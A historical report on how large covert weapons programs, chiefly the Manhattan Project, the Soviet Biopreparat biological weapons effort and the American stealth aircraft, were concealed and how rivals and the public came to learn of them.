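# How long large covert weapons programs stayed hidden and how they were exposed

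## What it means for a weapons program to be hidden

A covert weapons program is one whose existence, purpose or size its owner tries to keep from outsiders. Governments have run large ones for years, sometimes well over a decade, before a rival or the public had firm knowledge of them. How long such programs stay hidden and how they are exposed has long mattered to arms control, and is now also relevant to whether a state or a company could hide a lead in artificial intelligence.

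Much of the evidence comes from five cases. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organization set up in the 1970s, developed biological weapons under cover of medical and agricultural research. The United States Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for years before officials acknowledged it in 1988. Iraq hid much of its nuclear and biological work from inspectors before and after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2003 a US-led coalition invaded over weapons Iraq no longer had. Libya bought equipment abroad for a nuclear weapons program, which it gave up in December 2003. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold uranium enrichment technology to several states while intelligence services watched parts of it.

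### What is secret, and from whom

In these cases, "hidden" can refer to a program's *existence*, *purpose* or *extent*. When its existence is hidden, outsiders do not know that there is a program at all. When its purpose is hidden, they can see the buildings and staff but do not know what they are for. When its extent is hidden, they do not know how large or advanced the program is. Hiding a program's existence also hides its purpose and extent, but a rival may know that a program exists and what it is for and still badly overestimate or underestimate its size.

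Whether a program is hidden depends as much on who it is hidden from as on what is hidden. The general public relies on officials and journalists for information. A legislature approves the funding and can ask how it was spent. Allies may share some of the work and spy on the rest. International inspectors have a legal right of entry, though usually only to certain places. Rival intelligence services have no such right, but they have large budgets and can keep looking for years. Some of these groups may know about a program while others don't, so saying that it "stayed secret" means little without specifying what was secret and from whom.

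### Four dates

This report uses four dates to measure how long a program stayed hidden. The *start* is the date the owner set up the program as an organized effort with its own money and staff. *First suspicion* is the earliest date at which, on the known record, a rival government had a specific reason to suspect the program. A general belief that an enemy must be hiding something does not count. *Confirmation* is the date a rival government had evidence it treated as conclusive. *Public exposure* is the date the public learned of the program from good evidence.

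How long a program stayed hidden therefore depends on which two dates are compared. The time from the program's start to first suspicion is how long its owner avoided notice altogether. Between first suspicion and confirmation, the rival cannot yet prove its case, or perhaps cannot persuade its own leaders. The time from confirmation to public exposure may have little to do with the owner's skill, since the rival may keep quiet to protect a source.

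The date of confirmation depends on what a government accepted as proof, and governments sometimes accept false claims as proven. The date of first suspicion depends on which archives have opened, so historians tend to move it earlier as more files are released.

### The Manhattan Project as a test

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War shows how far the answers can diverge. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts its peak workforce at nearly 129,000, including military personnel. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein uses a once-secret personnel report to give a peak of 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944. Turnover was also high, averaging 20 percent a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Wellerstein estimates that about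 half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250.

The Manhattan Project's sites were too large to hide from the people who built them. Oak Ridge, the uranium town in Tennessee, grew to 75,000 inhabitants and Hanford to 50,000. Neither town appeared on any map, and few of the people employed there knew what they were helping to make, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. Each person was given only the information their task required, a practice called compartmentalization. This explains how the project could stay secret even as hundreds of thousands of workers left. Most of them could tell a neighbor that a huge secret plant existed, but they did not know what it was for.

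Even so, information often leaked. Security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, according to the project's official history, as reported in Secrecy News' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached on the devastating energy in minute quantities of uranium-235; investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A wartime newspaper article gave the name and location of Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge and hinted at explosives, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. These leaks revealed that the project existed and occasionally hinted at its purpose, but the public had no good evidence of an atomic bomb until President Truman announced the raid on Hiroshima on 6 August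 1945. The government released its own technical account, the Smyth Report, six days later, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Congress knew little more about the bomb than the public did. In 1944 it voted $800 million for the project under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members knew what the money would buy, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who inspected military sites for waste at his own expense, grew suspicious when officials would not let him into Oak Ridge. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, met with Engel and two colleagues to reassure him. In his memorandum of the meeting, Patterson (1945) recorded telling them that he himself did not know the nature of the project, only that it was the department's most secret and most important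 one and had eminent scientists behind it. Truman had also asked questions as a senator, but agreed when asked to trust the War Department. He learned of the project's existence the day after Roosevelt's death in April 1945, according to the National Park Service timeline.

The secrecy was aimed chiefly at Germany and, to a lesser degree, Japan. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* lists the aims as keeping the Axis powers ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons, giving Germany no reason to speed up its own work, and using the bomb with the greatest surprise. The secrecy held against both countries. German physicists heard rumors and suspected a British or American project, and rumors reached Japan too, but no German or Japanese spy got inside, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a U.S. Department of Energy history.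 In the terms set out above, Germany suspected the project but never confirmed it.

The Soviet Union, an ally at the time, did far better. Its intelligence service heard of British and American discussions of a bomb in September 1941 and later had sources at Los Alamos and several other places. The table draws on OSTI and, for Seborer, on Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019).

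| Source | Position | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British official | Probably the first word of the bomb discussions, 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, then at Los Alamos | British atomic research; detailed information on bomb design |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Data on implosion (setting off a plutonium core by compressing it) and other design matters |
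| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Information on the bomb, sent through his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg |
| Allan Nunn May | British physicist on the Canadian reactor project | What he had learned of the atomic work, in February 1945 |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Physicist on the same Canadian project | Information on its atomic work |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | "The formula for the 'A' bomb", in the words of his go-between |

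Los Alamos National Laboratory considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of the Los Alamos spies. Hall's material was less substantial, but Moscow could use it to check what Fuchs had provided. The device the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested in July 1945. OSTI estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, which implies that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in the early 1950s without any spies.

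American security officers caught some Soviet espionage attempts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. But they were constrained by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and put speed before everything else. In July 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance despite a counterintelligence report that Oppenheimer might still have Communist ties. Oppenheimer is not among the known spies, but a project that needs scarce talent quickly cannot be very selective about whom it admits. Those who did spy were mostly volunteers acting from conviction, which made them hard to identify in advance. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew about the other two.

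The people keeping the bomb secret did not realize that the secret had gotten out. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reported on a newly declassified page from an internal history written in 1944. The page expressed confidence that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from leaking. The espionage stayed secret much longer than the bomb did. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, but the public did not learn of Hall's role until 1995, or of Seborer's until Klehr and Haynes revealed it in 2019.

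How long the Manhattan Project stayed hidden depends on whom it was hidden from and whether the end point is first suspicion or confirmation. If it started in the summer of 1942, when the Army set up its special engineer district for the work, it stayed hidden from the American public for three years. Word reached Moscow almost a year before the district existed, so the time from start to first suspicion is negative. One historian puts Cairncross's first report as early as October 1940, though Cairncross denied in 1993 that he had passed on any atomic information. Soviet confirmation is harder to date. A reasonable choice is the summer of 1943, when an American source codenamed QUANTUM handed over secret information on one method of enriching uranium. By that measure, the project stayed secret from the Soviet Union for about a year. All of these answers are correct, but claims that the project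 shows how well or how badly big secrets keep usually rest on just one of them.

### How outsiders find out

The Soviet successes came mainly from *penetration*, in which a spy service recruits people inside a program or gains technical access to it. Penetration can reveal all three kinds of secret, and it can continue for years because the source stays in place. The Americans used it too. The FBI learned of Seborer's actions through Jack Childs, a senior American Communist secretly working for the bureau.

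A *defector* is an insider who leaves for a rival state and tells it what he or she knows. The standard example from these years is Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk in Soviet military intelligence who defected in Canada in 1945. Defectors can talk freely and at length, and they can explain a program's purpose, which a photograph cannot. But they know about the program only up to the day they leave, the program's owner soon notices they are gone, and the receiving government has to decide whether to believe people who may have reasons to exaggerate.

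*Intercepted communications* are messages that a rival collects and, if necessary, tries to decode. In a project codenamed Venona, American codebreakers worked for years on Soviet cables sent between 1940 and 1948, and the decoded messages exposed both Fuchs and Hall. Such delays are typical when the code is good. A lack of publications can also reveal a secret program. In April 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin that British and American publications on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped, and he correctly inferred, without any secret source, that the research had become secret.

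Satellite imagery did not exist in the 1940s. Photographs from orbit record a program's *physical footprint*, meaning the buildings, power use, emissions, residues and traffic that can be observed from outside. A satellite over Tennessee in 1944 would have shown a new industrial city, and its growth from month to month would have given a fair idea of the program's extent. Analysts would still have had to infer its purpose, because photographs show roofs, roads and cooling equipment but not the work inside the buildings.

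That inference is much harder with *dual-use* equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a precision machine tool can cut parts for pumps or for bombs. A rival can trace the orders, shipments and payments for such goods, but each purchase has an innocent explanation, so analysts must judge its purpose from the quantity, the combination of goods and the buyer.

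Unlike all of these, inspection happens with the state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body in Vienna, uses a system of accounting and inspections called *safeguards* to check that nuclear material has not gone from civilian use into weapons. A state reports how much material it holds and where, and inspectors compare the reports with measurements, seals and camera records. The system is good at detecting material missing from a declared plant but much less effective at detecting a plant the state never declared, because routine inspectors have no accounts to check there and may have no reason to visit.

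## A program hidden behind a civilian front: the Soviet Biopreparat

Unlike nuclear safeguards, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and became a party in 1975. During those years, it began building what became the world's largest biological weapons program. Much of the program was inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed medicines and vaccines.

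Biopreparat is a clear case of *concealment of purpose*, in which the state left the program's buildings and staff in view but misdescribed their work. An institute with a civilian name can recruit scientists, order laboratory equipment and occupy a building in the middle of a city more easily than one whose existence is secret. But its cover story has to satisfy everyone who comes near the work, including most of the people doing it.

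### Building the front

The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since 1928, and not always in secret. In a February 1938 speech reported by Western newspapers, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said the country was ready to use them against any enemy that used them first (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). By the late 1960s the program was producing little, and some in the Defense Ministry thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

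Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties who advised the Politburo, did much to revive the program. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected, Ovchinnikov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new genetic techniques for weapons. Pasechnik had never seen the memorandum and knew of it from friends at the Academy of Sciences. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov mainly wanted political power and research money. He supposedly remarked that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

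A top-secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein, so a few more institutes with fermenters looked unremarkable. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Biopreparat* dates the organization to 1973 and places it under the state agency for the microbiological industry. The dates probably differ because the organization took time to set up after it was ordered.

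*The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) reports that Biopreparat actually answered to the Defense Ministry's 15th Main Directorate, which went by the name Post Office Box A-1968. The ministry also had its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. In *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, the British journalist Mark Urban (1993) described how Biopreparat divided its share of the work. Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad studied how to make germs more effective weapons, but used only harmless vaccine strains because it was in a city. The plant at Obolensk, a safe distance from Moscow, grew real plague and anthrax bacteria, and Koltsovo in Siberia worked on lethal viruses. Staff tested the results on tethered animals on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea.

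### Cover stories and compartments

Every secret activity had a prepared cover story, known as a legend. Outsiders who learned that an institute was handling a dangerous virus were told that it was developing a vaccine. Regional officials who became curious about the research were told that it was secret because it concerned defense against germ attack. The second story was stronger because the convention allows defensive research and because it also explained the secrecy.

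A real defensive program, codenamed Problem 5, also supported the cover story. The country's anti-plague institutes, a public health network that predated the weapons program, did much of its work. Zilinskas found that their scientists, apart perhaps from some directors, knew nothing about the weapons. They still contributed to the weapons program because they had orders to report unusually virulent strains they found in the field to Biopreparat and the military.

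Most of the scientists and technicians on the weapons side did not know the overall purpose of their work either. Only the few people who held a special "F clearance" had access to the whole program. Pasechnik told Urban that nobody had explained to him why his institute existed, and that he worked it out from the top-secret documents he received as its director. Until he defected, he did not know that the work broke a treaty. In briefings, the KGB told staff in the secret laboratories that the United States was doing the same thing and that the Soviet Union had to keep up.

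Estimates of how many people worked behind the front vary, partly because they count different things. The table adds two recent press accounts to the sources above. *Секретное биологическое оружие СССР*, on the Russian news portal Rambler, attributes its staff figure to testimony before the US Congress by Kanatjan Alibekov (later known as Ken Alibek), a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected. Outlook India's *Irkutsk To Sverdlovsk* (2026) takes its number of sites from a State Department assessment.

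| Source | People | Sites | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 25,000 | Not given | Biopreparat in the 1980s |
| Federation of American Scientists, first estimate | 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defense Ministry laboratories | 20 to 30 | Military and civilian institutes |
| Federation of American Scientists, second estimate | More than 40,000, of whom 9,000 were scientists | At least 47 | Laboratories and test facilities |
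| Rambler, citing Alibek | 30,000 to 60,000 | 40 to 50 | Described as Biopreparat, in different years |
| Outlook India, citing the State Department | Not given | 40 to 50, plus the island test site | The whole Soviet program |

The first three rows are reasonably consistent. About 25,000 to 32,000 people in the institutes and another 10,000 in military laboratories would make 35,000 to 42,000. Totals of 60,000 or more are plausible only for the whole Soviet effort, including the Defense Ministry and the other ministries, and Rambler is the weakest of these sources. None of the totals counts only weapon makers. The Federation of American Scientists says Biopreparat's staff was split about evenly between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes, and puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens at only 1,000 to 2,000.

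### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Western suspicion arose from an event at a military institute that was not part of Biopreparat. In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million, died of anthrax. The disease mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, most dangerously, by inhaling the spores. The victims died an average of three days after falling ill.

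The authorities blamed meat. Posters and newspaper articles warned against eating uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints on the roads from the south confiscated and burned it. Clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Fire brigades washed down trees and building exteriors, which is hard to explain if the source was food. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

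Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Later that year Soviet journals described an outbreak among livestock south of the city and said that people had caught the disease from contaminated meat. American agencies believed that the victims had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. The disagreement was unresolved in 1988, when two Soviet physicians came to the United States to present the evidence for contaminated meat. They described 96 patients, 79 of them with the intestinal form of the disease, and said that all 64 deaths were among those 79. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for access to the city, took part in the meetings with three of his later co-authors. The four found the Soviet account plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

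Meselson's team got into the city in 1992 and 1993. By then, Russian pathologists had published findings from autopsies they performed in 1979. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarized these findings as evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores.

That established how the victims had caught anthrax but not where the spores had come from. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the source by mapping where the victims had been. Since the hospital records were gone, they reconstructed the cases from a list of the dead that the government had used to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives and survivors. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived. For 66 of the 77, they could work out where the patient had probably been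 during the day in the first week of April. Of these, 57 were in a narrow band about 4 kilometers long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived inside the band.

The exposure could be dated because five of the victims lived and worked elsewhere and had come to the area for army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening, so they must have inhaled the spores in the daytime that week. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records show that between those two dates the wind blew along the band only on 2 April, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. Winds from that direction made up fewer than 2 percent of the reports for the rest of the month. Sheep or cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages farther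 out on the same line, one of them 50 kilometers from the compound. Contaminated meat would not have produced human and animal cases along the path of the wind.

The usual explanation for the release is a missing or faulty filter, an account that Infection Control Today links to Alibek. *Opice přivázané u kůlů, bomby plné neštovic* (2026), in the Czech weekly Respekt, describes a night-shift technician who removed a clogged filter from a drying machine and left a note. The next shift leader missed the note and started the machine without the filter. The details are uncertain, because in Respekt's account the spores escaped at night, but the reservists can only have inhaled them by day.

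### Why the accident did not prove a program

Until 1992 the meat story was hard to disprove from abroad. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, animals had died south of the city, and people can get intestinal anthrax from contaminated meat. Soviet officials would not let independent scientists visit the city, which held the evidence that could have settled the matter.

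Even proof of a leak would not have settled whether the Soviet Union was violating the convention, which forbids germs in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore legally keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, and officials at Compound 19 told the Russian press after 1990 that they had been doing this. Later genetic evidence is consistent with their account. A team sequenced the genome from preserved tissue of two victims and found what its leader, Paul Keim, described to the journalist Judith Miller as "an ordinary strain", similar to ones the Soviets and Chinese had used for vaccines. Suspicion of a weapons program thus rested on inference from the number of deaths and the behavior of the authorities.

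The accident also pointed to a military compound, so it gave outsiders no particular reason to look at medical institutes in Leningrad or Siberia. It made Biopreparat more important, because the Soviet military closed the production plant at Sverdlovsk and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat ran the factory.

In a January 1984 report to Congress, Washington formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Moscow kept denying it, and the dispute remained unresolved for almost six years.

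### Pasechnik's defection and the Kremlin's response

Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989, according to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Zilinskas instead gives March 1989 in his 2016 paper, and his 2006 article says Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris. Urban, who interviewed Pasechnik, wrote that he defected during a business trip to Britain. October fits best with the Soviet documents, which show officials preparing for awkward questions that December.

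He was the first insider to explain what the institutes were for. He described a large system operating under a civilian name and its attempts to engineer new pathogens. His institute had built a chamber for explosive tests and rooms for spraying germs. It had worked on tularemia, a debilitating infection usually caught from animals, from 1983 to 1985, and then on plague. The aim was a strain resistant to the antibiotics Western doctors might use, but he said those experiments had not succeeded by the time he left. He also doubted that plague shells would be much use on a battlefield, since the disease takes time to develop, but thought an attack on a city of 100,000 could kill about half the population.

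Soviet officials knew how much he could reveal. Hoffman obtained their internal papers from the collection of Vitaly Katayev, who had worked on the Central Committee staff. A memorandum of 19 December 1989 records a decision to stand by the story that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a slightly more open draft, which proposed telling the West that the Soviet Union was investigating the accident, and possibly exchanging some information. Five days later the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected. He wrote that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's earlier statements that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Two Central Committee staff members complained that the ministry should never have circulated the draft.

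Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information private, apparently because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. President Bush did not mention it when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, saying they had information about a large secret program. Soviet officials were by then misleading Gorbachev as well as foreigners. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent him a letter about the program that Hoffman describes as highly selective.

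Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman considers the Zaikov letter firm evidence that Gorbachev knew some details by that date, but finds his earlier role unclear. Zilinskas writes that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the program back gradually. If so, he had known of the program for about three years by then.

Two days after the Zaikov letter, Secretary of State James Baker handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper setting out what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. The two were in a car on their way to see the monastery at Zagorsk, the town where the Defense Ministry had its institute for weaponizing viruses. In late July, officials met in Zaikov's office to write a reply stating "We have no biological weapons," which Shevardnadze delivered on 1 August.

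After long negotiations, British and American experts visited parts of the complex in January 1991. The hosts had a chance to show that the civilian story was true, but the experts left more suspicious than they had arrived. Unlike ordinary inspectors, they knew from an insider what to look for.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral agreement

On 11 April 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the Soviet program had existed and ordered it to stop. He had been the senior Communist Party official in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Alibek defected to the United States that autumn. Pasechnik had run one institute, but Alibek had been second in command of all of Biopreparat and had earlier run the Stepnogorsk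 factory, so he could describe how the research connected to production.

A rival government confirmed the program about 18 years after the edict of 1971, and the public had good evidence of it after 21. Both periods are two years shorter if the program is dated from 1973. Reports from Sverdlovsk had raised specific suspicion much earlier, about eight or nine years after the edict.

Western governments doubted that Yeltsin's order had ended the work. Urban obtained a letter of 24 August 1992 in which the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, told Moscow that parts of the program seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work toward industrial production of a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics. In December Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute. Pasechnik's successor as director, Yevgeny Sventitsky,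 told him the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons, but another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe him. The Russian foreign ministry had already told the United Nations otherwise.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a trilateral statement in which Russia promised to let the other two countries visit its biological facilities. Visits took place until 1994, but Russia would not admit visitors to the military sites. Its negotiators first wanted agreement on detailed rules and definitions. They also used a provision for reciprocal visits to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The process had ended by 1996. After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, the Russian government withdrew Yeltsin's admission and has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive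 research.

### Why Western services underestimated it

Western services detected at least part of the Biopreparat program. Outlook India reports that American assessments described a substantial program involving Biopreparat and the defense, agriculture and health ministries, but it does not make clear how many of these assessments predate Pasechnik's defection. The services lacked a way to tell which parts of a large civilian research system worked on weapons, since fermenters and plague strains have both civilian and military uses. Declassified American assessments from before about 1980 tend to describe Soviet capabilities, which analysts can assess when they know what equipment exists but not how it is used.

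The program also sat outside the defense industry ministries, which normally built Soviet weapons. Zilinskas points out that none of them worked on modern biotechnology, so someone watching them would have seen little sign of the program. Recruiting a senior officer might not have revealed much either. Between 1990 and 1993, researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners and analysts for a two-volume study of strategy, which does not contain the words "biology" or "biological". Zilinskas attributes this mainly to extreme compartmentalization. Because the work was about to become illegal, the authorities classified it more highly than even the nuclear program.

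The Federation of American Scientists states in a profile that Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The claim is hard to assess because the profile gives it without a source and without specifying the earlier estimate or whether "larger" refers to staff, sites or money. Pasechnik had no access to Western estimates, so the comparison must have come from someone who received his information. An official with a remarkable new source may be inclined to stress how much it changed. It is easy to believe that the services had badly underestimated the program, given how they reacted, but the tenfold figure is better treated as an impression than as a measurement.

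### What is still unknown

Nearly everything outsiders know about the program comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas considered the Defense Ministry's part of the program larger and more important, but noted in 2006 that nobody from the ministry had yet spoken truthfully about it. His interviewees could only guess how commanders had meant to use the weapons, and many thought the target was China. It is also unclear what happened to the engineered strains and the instructions for producing them, though Zilinskas presumes they are still in military collections and state archives.

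The US State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) says that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and has an offensive one today. The public version offers little direct evidence of weapons work and relies mostly on circumstantial evidence: the military sites are still closed, Russia's yearly declarations under the convention have never mentioned them, disclosing anything about the old program is a crime, and renovation continues at the institute in Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad).

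*The Washington Post* examined satellite images of that renovation taken from May 2022 onward and found ten new buildings totaling more than 23,000 square meters, according to haqqin.az's *Россия будет испытывать биологическое оружие* (2024). Several have features of laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, and four have unusually extensive ventilation equipment. The institute's head, Sergei Borisevich, said that it develops medical protection against germ weapons. Western intelligence officials and biodefense experts told the *Post* that they could not tell from the images whether the purpose was offensive, because a laboratory that studies Ebola for a vaccine may look the same from outside as one that studies it for a weapon.

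In 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL investigated a second new laboratory, on Lisy Island in a reservoir northwest of Moscow. It belongs to the civilian Federal Medical-Biological Agency, but its director spent years at the Sergiyev Posad institute working on viruses such as Ebola and Marburg. Leitenberg thinks the timing and the appointments may point to military work under the agency's civilian status, according to Libertatea's *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete despre arme*. That would repeat the Biopreparat arrangement, but the evidence so far is limited to staff careers and construction dates, and Russia denies any weapons research.

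In the autumn of 2026 a worker at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia. Russian authorities said they had found no link to the microbes she worked with and no accident at the institute, but they isolated nearly 200 of her contacts and tested them repeatedly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Reading Russia's Silence* summarizes a discussion on 19 October at which Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, pointed out this contrast. He asked what laboratory mishap had exposed her if she died of plague, and why the response had been so sweeping if it was ordinary pneumonia.

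## Secret aircraft that their owner chose to reveal: the American stealth programs

The purpose of American stealth aircraft was never much of a secret. Engineers had been trying for decades to make aircraft harder to see on radar, and American officials said openly that they were working on it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Pentagon hid how far it had gotten. This is *concealment of extent*, in which outsiders know roughly that a technology exists but not whether it works, how well, or what form it takes.

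A stealth program can stay secret despite a good deal of publicity, because people can know that a rival is interested in evading radar without knowing how to stop it. But an aircraft is of little use until it flies where people can see it. That is partly why the US government announced most of its secret stealth programs itself.

### What had to be protected

A radar sends out radio pulses and listens for the echo. An aircraft's radar cross section expresses the strength of that echo as an area. Designers can reduce it through shape. The F-117's surface was made of flat panels, tilted to reflect most of a radar beam away from the radar. Coatings that absorb radio waves weaken much of the remaining echo. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also lists shielded engine inlets, coated windshields and cooled exhaust among the methods it pursued.

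The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of its radar cross section, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back. Cutting the cross section to a tenth still leaves the radar with 56 percent of its range. To cut the range to a tenth, designers must cut the cross section to a ten-thousandth. Because only very large reductions help an aircraft much, the exact cross section mattered far more than the general idea of reducing it. A defender who knew the figure could work out how closely to space radars, and one who knew the shapes and materials could look for angles or frequencies at which they worked badly.

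The theory behind stealth was public. Lockheed's engineers drew on equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962, and the CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) judged from open publications that the Soviets understood the theory about as well as the Americans did. The Soviet Union lacked Lockheed's experience of building a stealth aircraft and measuring the result.

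### From Have Blue to the F-117

Lockheed won the contract for a stealth demonstrator, codenamed Have Blue, in April 1976, according to Lockheed Martin. Have Blue first flew on 1 December 1977 at Groom Lake, the Nevada test site popularly called Area 51 (Ponder, *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*). Over 18 months, one aircraft made 36 flights and another made 52, and mechanical problems destroyed both (Scofield, *1 Dec 1977*).

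The Pentagon had tightened secrecy before the first flight. William Perry, the Under Secretary of Defense for research, later said that by the summer of 1977 the technology clearly could work for manned aircraft. The department increased its investment tenfold and classified even the program's existence.

The F-117 followed quickly. Lockheed Martin dates the contract to November 1978, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) puts the decision in December. Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)* dates the first flight to 18 June 1981, so November fits better with the official figure of 31 months from decision to first flight. It also says the aircraft's only unit, the 4450th Tactical Group, became operational in October 1983. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until 10 November 1988.

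### How the Air Force kept the aircraft out of sight

Stealth was what officials now call a *special access program*, one whose details, and sometimes existence, the government restricts beyond ordinary classification. Even people with a top-secret clearance cannot get access to such a program unless they are on its own list. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), the Pentagon gave stealth this status in 1977, when very few members of Congress, if any, knew of it. The Armed Forces Journal reported that as late as August 1980, with spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, only a few dozen government officials knew the details.

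Access lists could not hide the aircraft from cameras, so the Air Force also used isolated sites. Declassified documents compiled by Richelson (2013) show that Area 51 was central to the stealth programs of the 1970s and 1980s. The operational F-117s went to another isolated airfield, at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada. Crews kept them in hangars by day, out of view of satellites, and flew them at night. Most support staff lived around Las Vegas and commuted to the range.

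The 4450th also flew A-7s, an older, ordinary attack jet. The unit could fly these openly, and its pilots could talk about them when people asked about their work. Biopreparat used a similar kind of cover story, but this one only had to account for one unit at two Nevada bases.

### The announcement of August 1980

The broader secret, that the United States had working stealth technology, lasted about three years. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the Armed Forces Journal, had written a fairly detailed article from unclassified sources, but he withheld it at the Pentagon's request. The headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane* called stealth a secret that had been out since 1976. On 28 June 1980 *The Washington Post* described a secret bomber that radar could not detect. Perry and the official in charge of security policy decided to ignore the story, hoping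 nobody would pick it up, but in mid-August *Aviation Week*, the *Post* and ABC television all ran reports.

On 22 August, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and Perry held a press conference, transcribed in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980). Brown said that the technology existed and worked, and that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept aircraft built with it. Perry then described a "new security line" that comes close to defining concealment of extent. The Pentagon would continue to protect the specific techniques, how well each one worked, the characteristics of particular vehicles, each program's funding, and the schedules.

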